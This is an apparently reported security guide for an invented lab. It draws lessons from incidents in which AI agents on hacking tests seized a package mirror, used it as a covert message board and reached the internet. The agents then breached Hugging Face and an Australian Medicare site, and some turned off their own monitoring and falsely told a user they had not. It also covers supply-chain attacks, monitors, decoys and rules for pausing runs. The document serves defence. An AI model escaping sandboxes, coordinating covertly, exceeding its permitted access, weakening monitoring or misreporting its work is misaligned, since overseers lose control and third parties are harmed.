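Agents used the mirror because they could reach little else. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the mirror, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a file it was missing. Many jobs could read and write there, so notes like this grew into the agents' message board.

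JFrog, which makes Artifactory, similarly warns in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into a shared memory. It advises defenders to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach.

Alder could avoid both problems by splitting its mirror in two. An importer with internet access would download approved packages, check them and copy them to an internal store. Training jobs could read from the store but not write to it or contact the importer, and the store would have no route to the internet. An agent that took over the store could tamper with its packages but would still be unable to reach the internet.

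The drawback is that researchers would have to wait for any package that nobody had imported yet. Alder could shorten the wait by importing common packages in advance or building them into its container images.

### How a trusted image name came to return other content

On 9 July, agents began attacking the mirror's stored container images. Jobs usually request an image by name, and the mirror keeps copies of the images it has fetched. A flaw let the agents make the mirror fetch an image from an outside account they were using and save it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a set of hacking tests.

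Any job that then downloaded the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version and run it automatically. The agents were trying to get the target machine in their own hacking test to run it, which would have let them control the target and complete the test. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any job downloaded or ran the image.

Pinning would have limited the attack, because a job that requested the trusted image by its hash would have failed to start instead of running the agents' version. But the lab has to get the hash from the image's publisher or from its own build system. If Alder had copied the hash from the mirror after the substitution, it would have pinned the agents' image.

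JFrog published the flaw on 12 August and rated it medium. A lab that rushes fixes only for high and critical flaws might have left it open for weeks, even though it let agents replace a trusted image. Alder should judge a flaw by both the vendor's rating and what the affected system does for its training jobs.

### JFrog's fixes and the flaws that followed

JFrog says OpenAI reported the flaws immediately and that JFrog then released fixes for all customers. JFrog updated its cloud service, but customers running Artifactory on their own servers, as OpenAI did, had to install the fixes themselves.

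JFrog published 43 flaws in Artifactory in under five weeks.

| Date | What JFrog published |
|---|---|
| 27 July | 13 flaws |
| 12 August | 25 flaws, including the one behind the image substitution |
| 25 August | 4 flaws |
| 28 August | 1 critical flaw that could make an outsider with network access an administrator |

JFrog's release notes of 27 July credited OpenAI staff with finding eight of the flaws (Willison, 2026). In the same notes, published in *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, JFrog warns that attackers could combine several flaws into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production.

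JFrog also says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't say which event. The claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI discovered the compromise of its mirror on 5 July and reported a flaw to JFrog the next day, but agents were still exploiting other unknown flaws on 8, 9 and 13 July. The claim might make sense if JFrog was counting from the alert on 19 July, though even then "fully patched" could only cover the flaws known at the time.

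The critical flaw published on 28 August affected Artifactory's default settings. CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit five days later, on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). A lab that patched its mirror in July and then returned to a monthly schedule could have been exposed for most of September.

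On 5 September, JFrog turned off remote installation of plugins by default. In June, agents had installed plugins on OpenAI's mirror to run their own commands there. The change removes one route they used, but anyone who already controls the server's files can still add plugins.

JFrog has since put many of its release details behind a customer login. On 26 October, it announced fixes for several high-severity flaws without saying what they were, to protect customers who hadn't upgraded yet. This may slow attackers, but it also makes it harder for a lab to decide how urgent an update is. A lab that uses Artifactory should make sure someone on call can log in and read the full notes.

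### What OpenAI changed and what it still had to finish

OpenAI's August report lists its security measures under the heading "Changes made", but the wording of several entries shows that the work was unfinished.

| Measure | Status in August |
|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code | Required |
| Two separate layers of network isolation for that code | In place |
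| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs, apart from a cached web service | In place |
| Removal of the mirror from the affected research environment | Finished |
| Tighter limits on internet access across all research clusters | Under way |
| Isolation, restriction or replacement of other shared services | Under way |
| Regular automated security tests using OpenAI's own models | Tools in development |
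| Continual attacks on its own defences by AI agents | First assessments under way; continual testing planned |

Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw of this kind to take over one of OpenAI's servers. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which puts another barrier between untrusted code and the server.

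But virtual machines alone would not have prevented the July attack. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and one agent then got out through the mirror.

The two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, are supposed to work independently. If each wrongly let through one attempt in 100 and their failures were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. But if both layers allow connections to the same mirror, an agent that takes over the mirror gets past both. OpenAI's unfinished work on shared services may therefore matter more than the second layer.

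The cached web service needs particular attention because it also brings in outside content for research jobs. In May, agents used an earlier version of it to write to Hugging Face and set up relays there. OpenAI now lets some lower-risk jobs fetch live pages through the service, which it approves case by case. If the service can send requests that change things on other websites, agents could misuse it in a similar way again.

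Testing has to continue because networks keep changing. OpenAI notes that several unrelated changes, made days or weeks apart, can combine to open a gap. Alder could regularly run a harmless program in every type of sandbox to try to reach an outside address, both directly and through each shared service. The program should also try to leave a message for a program in another sandbox. OpenAI's agents communicated through the mirror before they used it to reach the internet, so a test for internet access alone would have missed that communication.

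### The LiteLLM compromise

Outsiders can also put malicious code into packages, which a mirror will then deliver even when it is working correctly. In March 2026, attackers did this with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. It gets nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

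Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. At LiteLLM's average rate, users would download about 88,000 copies in 40 minutes, but many would be older versions they had pinned.

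LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that their build system used. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and three weaknesses gave them a way into LiteLLM:

- The build system didn't pin Trivy, so it ran the altered version.
- Its steps all shared one environment, so the scanner could reach secrets meant for other steps.
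- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing releases.

The attackers apparently used the stolen credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main public source, so reading that source would not have warned anyone, but comparing it with the packages would have revealed the difference. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

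**The damage spread to companies that supply AI labs.** On 1 April, eight days after the malicious release, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of firms affected. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, mainly for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (The Next Web, 2026), and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

It is less clear what the attackers took from Mercor. A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and the company's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about this, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After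 LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cited Wired.

A lab could therefore have lost private data because of a scanner in a library's build system, even if the lab had never used the scanner or installed the library. These reports concern theft, but customers of a breached vendor should also check for tampering. They can compare the vendor's current files with the hashes they saved at delivery, and set aside anything delivered since the breach began until the vendor can show that nobody changed it.

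### How labs handled other package compromises

On 31 March, a week after the LiteLLM release, attackers compromised Axios, a code library. An OpenAI build job ran the malicious version while preparing Mac applications, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac applications are genuine.

On 11 May, attackers put malicious code into packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. The code spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some published by the French AI lab Mistral. OpenAI found the malware on two employees' devices.

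| Company and incident | What the attackers reached | Main response | Weakness the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, through Trivy | Publishing credentials | Paused releases, replaced credentials and checked older versions | Unpinned scanner, shared environment and long-lived credentials |
| OpenAI, through Axios | A build job that used a signing certificate | Replaced the certificate, though theft was unlikely | A movable version label and no waiting period for new packages |
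| OpenAI, through TanStack | Two devices and some credentials in code repositories | Replaced credentials and certificates; restricted code releases | New protections hadn't reached those devices |
| Mistral, through TanStack | One developer's device; Mistral's published packages | Listed the affected versions and signs of infection | An affected device |

LiteLLM's account is the most useful to other developers because it explains each step that failed. LiteLLM also compared its earlier releases with the source code and published hashes for those it found clean. Mistral (2026) gave precise instructions for finding its malicious packages but didn't explain how malware on one device led to their publication.

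After the Axios incident, OpenAI began setting its software to refuse packages below a minimum age. Nearly six weeks later, the two devices still didn't have that setting, which OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says would have prevented the download. A lab should start such a rollout with the people who can publish software or open sensitive repositories.

Other labs could copy how OpenAI handled its Mac certificates. It blocked Apple's approval of any new software signed with the old certificate, but gave users about a month to update before cancelling it, because cancelling it at once would have stopped people from installing OpenAI's existing applications. OpenAI planned to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

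Waiting even one day to install updates would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral packages, which were available for hours at most. But a lab that waited a week for every update would have left the critical Artifactory flaw unpatched after attackers began exploiting it. Alder should wait a few days by default and let two people approve an urgent security fix sooner, after checking that it comes from the real publisher.

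Mistral also advises users to check private mirrors, caches and container images. A mirror can keep serving a malicious package after the public source has removed it, so Alder has to delete its own copies too.

### What to require from vendors and platforms

Alder can't inspect its suppliers' systems whenever it likes, so its contracts have to specify what suppliers will provide before and after a breach. The figures here are reasonable starting points for negotiation, not an official standard.

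| Subject | What Alder could require |
|---|---|
| Notice | A warning within 24 hours of a suspected breach that could affect Alder, with regular updates |
| Logs | Records of who read or changed Alder's files, kept for a year and available within a day |
| Separation of customers | Separate storage and keys, with tests showing that one customer can't reach another's files |
| Clean builds | Hashes and signed provenance records from an isolated build system |
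| Testing | An annual attack test by Alder on a copy of the service, or a full report from an independent tester |

The notice period should start when the vendor suspects a breach, because confirmation can take weeks. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, but Alder can pause deliveries with little disruption while it waits for more information. The contract should also cover the vendor's own suppliers. According to TechInformed, Mercor's projects could use Slack, Airtable and Notion, so a customer's information might be in several other companies' systems.

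Logs need to go back further than the breach. OpenAI's agents first used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, 64 days before Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of that use by the time customers knew to ask.

Separation between customers matters most when a vendor works for competing labs, as Mercor does. Before the July break-in, agents took full control of one customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base for the attack. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between customers, but at Hugging Face a single credential gave access to several clusters. Alder should ask what an intruder with one customer's access, or one employee's credentials, could reach.

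**A compromised build can still carry a valid signature.** The malicious TanStack packages had valid signatures and provenance records naming the right source and build process, because the attackers had got code into the project's build system. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the system let one build leave altered files for another and let code inside a build access the identity used for signing. SLSA's third build level requires isolation that would have blocked this attack, so the packages did not meet it, although some reports said they did.

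Besides requesting the records, Alder should therefore ask vendors how they isolate their builds. For important software, an independent group can rebuild the package from the same source on separate machines. If the build process always produces identical files, any difference between the two versions deserves investigation. SLSA also notes that the malicious TanStack packages came from failed build runs, so an alert for such releases could have shortened the exposure by hours.

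The contract clause that gives Alder the right to test should name the systems covered, the dates and a contact who can stop the test, because attacking a shared service without permission could harm other customers and break the law. The NCSC's principles for supply chain security recommend building a right to audit into contracts and requiring suppliers to do the same with their own suppliers.

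A large platform may refuse special terms for a small lab, and most open-source projects have no contract to negotiate. Alder can still limit what it shares with platforms and vendors, for example by keeping its private evaluation sets off a platform that won't share access logs and sending a data vendor only the examples the vendor needs for the current project. For open-source packages, Alder has to rely on its own pinning, waiting periods and sandboxes.

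## Monitoring model development and deciding when to stop a run

Pinning, waiting periods and sandboxes all fail sometimes. A lab then depends on people to notice that a run (one job in which a model trains, takes a test or works for the lab's staff) has gone outside its limits, and to stop it. OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package mirror about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued.

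### What to record

A lab needs the same basic records for training, evaluation and internal use, since one model may pass through all three. Before July, OpenAI used systems to monitor models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most internal coding work. These systems did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack, according to OpenAI, so the company was monitoring some of its riskiest runs less closely than its routine ones.

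| What to record | What should stand out | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission changes | An administrator account that no employee created | On 26 June, agents created two within 22 minutes of gaining administrator access |
| Network connections, including those that shared services make for a job | A package mirror contacting a site that has no packages | On 8 July, agents reached a public bug tracker through the mirror |
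| Reads of weights and secrets | One account reading far more than usual | On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets |
| Changes to datasets, task environments and graders | A change that comes from inside a run | On 19 July, an agent took over part of the live test it was taking |
| Activity on the host, the machine beneath the sandbox | A sandboxed program gaining control of the machine | On 19 July, agents took over a server |
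| Agents' tool use | Repeated attempts after a refusal | On 8 May, an agent without internet access kept looking for a way to fetch online files |

Each log entry should identify the run, the checkpoint and the account. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the mirror, so the credential alone could not show which job had made a request.

A lab can detect some problems only by comparing runs. For example, one agent leaving a small file on a mirror looks like an accident, but hundreds of agents reading and writing in the same place are probably communicating. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends collecting logs centrally and looking for patterns across agents' runs, such as shared credentials and repeated probing.

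Alder, the invented lab, should keep these records for at least a year, as it requires its vendors to do. The earliest file agents are known to have written to OpenAI's mirror dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led to the investigation.

Alder can't watch every run equally closely, but it can tell which ones are more likely to cause trouble. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A lab may not know that a task is impossible, but it knows when no model has solved it and can watch long attempts at such tasks more carefully.

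In training, Alder also has to watch for slow changes. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the July model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Alder should count serious cases separately, because the total can hide such a rise. It should also decide before training starts the rate at which it will stop the run, because every rewarded case can strengthen the behaviour.

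### Keeping logs out of reach

An intruder who takes over a machine can usually edit any log stored on it. Alder's machines should therefore send each entry straight to storage that a different team runs under separate accounts. The machines should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

The monitoring system's own credentials need separate storage too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the secrets agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI has not reported that the agents used them, but someone with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool.

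An agent may also weaken monitoring during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. In one, a user had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history, and the agent later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

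OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, but a lab doesn't need one to prevent a repeat. Alder should give no agent permission to change monitoring settings, whatever its task, and should require two employees to approve such changes. The logging system should also alert the on-call staff if a busy server sends no log entries for five minutes.

An agent's transcript of its own work is useful evidence, but Alder should check it against records made outside the sandbox. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified parts in some of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the two groups may have been looking at different copies.

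### Decoy credentials

Lee recommends planting decoy credentials, which are fake passwords and tokens. They work only if any attempt to use one alerts the on-call staff. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research environment.

Alder should put a different decoy secret in each place where it stores secrets and keep a private list of their locations. If someone tries to use a decoy, Alder can then tell which store the intruder has read, even if that store's logs didn't record the access.

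A few decoys can protect a large store of secrets. Suppose Alder adds 10 decoys to 990 real secrets, and an intruder tries 100 of the 1,000 at random. The intruder has about a 65% chance of picking at least one decoy. With 30 decoys among the 1,000, the chance rises to about 96%.

Decoys would probably have worked well against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents tested the users' tokens they found before sharing them. Decoys would not have helped in May, when agents built their first message board with a credential that OpenAI had given them.

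Some hacking tests invite agents to use any credentials they find. For those tests, Alder should place its decoy credentials outside the systems the agents are allowed to attack, so an attempt to use one shows that an agent has left the test. Alder should also tell the team that scans for leaked secrets which credentials are decoys, or the scanner may trigger them.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

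OpenAI's staff had signs of trouble three times before the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a fourth alert led them to discover the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not describe a response | Agents kept using the mirror |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network as part of a hacking test and using the mirror to reach other systems | Advised that the run did not have to stop | Within two days, agents were running their own code on the mirror |
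| 4–5 July | An outage, then proof that someone had administrator control of the mirror | Took the mirror offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the mirror | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Staff connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July |

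On the first three occasions, staff detected the problem, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. One team saw the forbidden internet access in May, and knowing about it would have changed how anyone read the June alert. By 5 July, responders had found a serious compromise, but their leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the mirror as a broken and compromised service and repaired it. Someone with all three pieces of information would have had good reason to ask whether the agents should be running at all.

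OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 19 July. The entire attack on Hugging Face took place between those dates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that it failed to warn the researchers running the test.

Jake Williams, an outside expert whom IANS consulted, argues that it was "nothing short of negligence" for OpenAI to know agents were exploiting the mirror and still not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. After the outage, OpenAI made fixes to prevent a repeat, but it also needed a way to find out if they failed. An alert whenever the rebuilt mirror contacted an unfamiliar site might have gone off within minutes on 8 July.

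OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier. The details of who knew what come from the company, because Wijk and colleagues did not review its internal investigation.

Different teams describe the same behaviour in different terms, which is part of the difficulty. An alignment researcher may see an agent cheating on a task, while a security analyst sees a network scan and an engineer sees an overloaded server. Alder should put every team's reports of such behaviour in one incident register. Before closing an alert, the person on call should search the register for earlier reports about the same model, test or service. If someone had recorded the observation from late May, a search for the mirror on 27 June would have found it.

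### How soon OpenAI could have paused the runs on 19 July

OpenAI has since set deadlines for responding to alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

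The table applies these deadlines to 19 July.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the later deadlines would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert | The first 30 minutes begin |
| 12:33 | | Staff have received the alert |
| 13:03 | | Staff have paused the runs |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 secrets | |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | |

A pause at 13:03 would have come before agents took over the server at 15:59, and more than four and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. It would also have come an hour and 40 minutes before the timeline's entry for the secrets at 14:43, but some of the secrets may have left the store before then, so a pause might not have protected all of them.

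OpenAI set these deadlines for the system that monitors models' reasoning and actions, but the alert on 19 July came from a security tool that monitors accounts and machines. OpenAI's August report gives no equivalent deadline for that tool. Even under the new rules, staff might not have put some unusual account activity in the most serious class. Alder should set one deadline for each level of severity and apply it to every alert at that level, whichever tool raises it.

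Alder also has to define a false alarm. Under a loose reading of the new rule, OpenAI's responders could have called the 27 June alert a false alarm because they had traced it to a hacking test. Alder should call an alert a false alarm only if the activity stayed within limits that the run's owner wrote down beforehand.

The pause also has to cover enough runs. Agents in two separate test runs were attacking OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and they used different models. Stopping only the first run that responders identified could have left the other running. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop every run of a given type, agent or test at once.

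### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another AI system can read it for signs of trouble. The reasoning can reveal the purpose of an action that looks harmless in a log. For example, a request to a package mirror may be an ordinary installation or an attempt to reach the internet, and the reasoning often shows which. In July, one agent described what it was doing to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

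OpenAI's new monitoring system works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable and more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and the sequence of events. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For its newer Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation of Astra and similar models before staff can use them.

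The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it covers, although the figure varies widely. For every 100 chips running monitored models, Alder would need about 20 more.

OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained settings from a Hugging Face machine. By that estimate, the page would have come at least five hours before an agent shared 14 users' tokens on the message board. If responders had then paused the runs promptly, they could have prevented the attack.

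The estimate is plausible, since the agents were very open about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. For its investigation, the company had improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate may be weak evidence of how well it would catch something new. An alert also does not stop anything by itself, as the one on 27 June showed.

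OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that this kind of monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Alder should use this monitoring as one layer alongside account, network and host records, which don't depend on what a model writes.

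### Handling a thousand false alarms a day

Suppose Alder does a million runs a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That is 1,000 false alarms a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each takes ten minutes to check, Alder needs seven people checking alerts around the clock.

Suppose ten runs a day go outside their limits and the monitor catches nine of them. Staff would have to look through 1,009 alerts to find those nine. After a few days, they would probably start to assume that every alert was false.

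Alder can add a second stage, in which a more capable AI system investigates each alert before a person sees it. If this stage dismisses 98% of the false alarms and one of the nine real cases, staff receive 20 false alarms and eight real cases, which they can check in under five hours. Alder would then miss two of the ten real cases instead of one, so it should regularly have people examine a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

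Grouping related alerts also helps. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board in July, and a monitor that judged each agent separately could have raised 1,200 alerts about one event. If Alder groups alerts that involve the same service or credential, staff see a single large incident, which is much harder to dismiss as one odd run.

### What each level of severity should trigger

OpenAI is developing a framework to match kinds of behaviour to levels of response. It has named some of the behaviours, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, but has not published the levels. IANS likewise recommends setting clear thresholds for scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls, and deciding the response in advance.

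Alder could start with four levels.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries a blocked address once and moves on | Record it and review it that week |
| 2 | An agent keeps probing for a way around a block | Tell the run's owner and the security team the same day |
| 3 | An agent communicates with other runs without permission, or obtains a credential it was not given | Page the on-call staff, who pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
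| 4 | An isolated run reaches the internet, uses a decoy credential, gains administrator rights or weakens monitoring | Pause the run automatically, then investigate |

Under these rules, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's team saw in late May would have been level 4 and the message board level 3. Alder would have paused the runs more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

A run that is supposed to involve hacking needs written exceptions. Its owner should list the machines that agents may attack and the credentials they may use. Taking over the package mirror, which is not on the list, is still a level 4 incident.

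OpenAI warns customers that an action may already be complete when its monitoring flags a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. Alder should therefore require approval before the few actions it could not reverse, such as publishing a model or sending data outside the company. OpenAI's coding product has a similar check: a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions before it goes ahead. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident.

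### Who can stop a run and who can restart it

At Alder, the researcher in charge of a run and any on-call responder should be able to pause it without asking for permission. A pause should cut the run's network access and save its state, so that investigators keep the evidence and researchers lose little work.

Unnecessary pauses are usually affordable. Suppose each one stops 1,000 chips for two hours at $3 per chip per hour, which costs $6,000. If only one in 20 level 4 alerts is real, Alder spends 19 × $6,000 = $114,000 on false alarms for each real incident it stops. The delay to research adds to this, but an incident can cost far more. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the July incident. Alder's managers should make clear that nobody will get into trouble for pausing a run in good faith, or staff will hesitate to pause one during a real incident.

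The system also has to work when nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI is developing a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Alder should test its own system by starting a harmless run that breaks a level 3 rule, preferably at a weekend, and timing how long staff take to stop it.

Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it. Two people should approve the restart, at least one of them from outside the team that owns the run, because researchers with a deadline have a strong reason to accept the first reassuring explanation. The approvers should record what caused the alert, what has changed since and how the lab would notice if the change failed. Under this rule, OpenAI's hacking tests could not have resumed on 7 July until someone outside the test team had agreed that the rebuilt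 mirror was safe to use.

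## Notifying others, publishing findings and resuming work

A lab has to warn the hosting platform and anyone who downloaded an altered model before it has all the facts, because containing the breach internally does not protect them. The platform may not know which of its keys an intruder holds, and people will keep running the altered model until someone tells them. Later, the lab has to decide when it can safely resume its own work.

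### Whom to tell first

The lab should start with whoever can stop the most harm, which usually gives this order.

| Order | Whom to tell | What they can do | What the lab should send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hosting platform | Cancel credentials, block files and search its logs | Account names, files, times and network addresses |
| 2 | Other affected companies | Replace their credentials or fix a flaw | The details that concern them |
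| 3 | Users of an altered model | Stop using it | File names, hashes and dates |
| 4 | Regulators | Check the response and warn others | What the law requires |
| 5 | Law enforcement | Investigate and obtain records the lab can't get | A timeline and a contact |
| 6 | The public | Judge whether the breach affects them | Confirmed facts and the time of the next update |

If someone's life is in danger, the lab should call the authorities before anyone else. A lab that publishes open-weight models doesn't know who most of its users are, so it can only warn them publicly. Legal deadlines may pass while staff are still talking to the platform, so different people should handle different notices.

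OpenAI roughly followed this order in its July notices. It reported the first flaw in its package mirror to JFrog on 6 July, the day after responders found the compromise. On 20 July it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and it told the public the next day. A week later, it was still notifying services whose users' accounts the agents had entered.

The lab should phone the platform's security team instead of using a shared chat channel. The July agents had stolen keys to Hugging Face's staff messaging, so an intruder might have been able to read a warning sent that way. Alder, the invented lab, keeps a printed list of its suppliers' emergency numbers and checks it every quarter.

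Police may ask a lab to hold back some details. Alder can agree to delay an account of how the intruder got in, but not a warning that users need to protect themselves. A lab whose own agents did the hacking also needs legal advice before it talks to the police. The law in such cases is unclear, because a hacking offence may require someone to have broken in knowingly, as the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

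### The notices to Hugging Face and to Medicare

In June, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

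| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI had identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The victim's staff saw the notice | 20 July | 11 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which helps explain why it took almost eight weeks to notice. It then waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, a delay that the review does not explain. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken too long (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)).

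The notice was also easy to overlook. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before staff saw the message in a daily check. The email was about a "security vulnerability", so a busy reader might have taken it for one of many reports of a possible flaw, without realising that an agent had already used it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

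Hugging Face was much easier to reach because it was already investigating the intrusion and the two companies had been in contact since 17 July. A victim unaware of a breach needs a more forceful notice. The lab should open by stating that someone has already gained access, and should keep trying other contacts until a person confirms that they have read the notice. If Alder gets no reply within two hours, it phones the organisation, then the country's cyber security agency.

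### What to put in a first notice

A lab can publish a useful notice within hours if it separates what it has confirmed from what it does not yet know. Willison noted that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it said the model behind the attack was "still not known". Users could replace their tokens without knowing which model it was.

OpenAI's notice of 21 July was less careful about the agents' motives. The company called its findings preliminary but wrote that all the evidence pointed to models fixated on finding a solution to the test. In August, OpenAI explained that many agents had found the right answer days earlier and continued because they misunderstood the scorer. The first notice also called one of the models "pre-release", and OpenAI clarified a week later that it had never meant to release that model. A lab can avoid such revisions by describing only what the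 intruder did until investigators have studied the records.

OpenAI handled the updates to its notice well. It dated them and put them above the original text, which it left in place, so readers could see what had changed.

The notice still drew criticism. Hutchins called it a PR announcement first and an admission second. OpenAI did use it to invite defenders to apply for access to its models, a step Alder would postpone. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report but at first gave no date (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). It came out 36 days after the first notice. A full investigation can easily take that long, but a lab can still say when its next update will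 come, even if it may have little to add.

Suppose someone altered the chat template of Alder's open-weight model on 14 July, and Alder found out on 20 July. Its first notice could read:

> Between 14 and 20 July, an intruder changed the chat template of Alder's public model on Hugging Face. Anyone who downloaded the model in that period should stop using it and check the files against the list on Alder's website. Alder has compared the weights with its own copy and found no changes. It has not yet checked its older models and does not know how the intruder got in. Alder will publish an update by 18:00 UTC on 21 July.

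The sentence about the weights is more useful than a bare "no evidence of tampering" because it includes how Alder checked them.

### Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded

Alder can't delete its model from other people's computers, so it has to help them find and replace their copies. It takes five steps:

1. **Block the altered version.** Alder saves the altered files as evidence, then asks the platform to stop serving that revision. Uploading clean files is not enough, because users who pinned the altered revision will keep receiving it.
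2. **Release the clean files under a new version number.** If Alder quietly restored the old version, users could not tell from the number which files they had.
3. **Publish the hashes of the altered and clean files.** Alder signs the list and puts it on its own website, since the intruder may still have access to the model's page.
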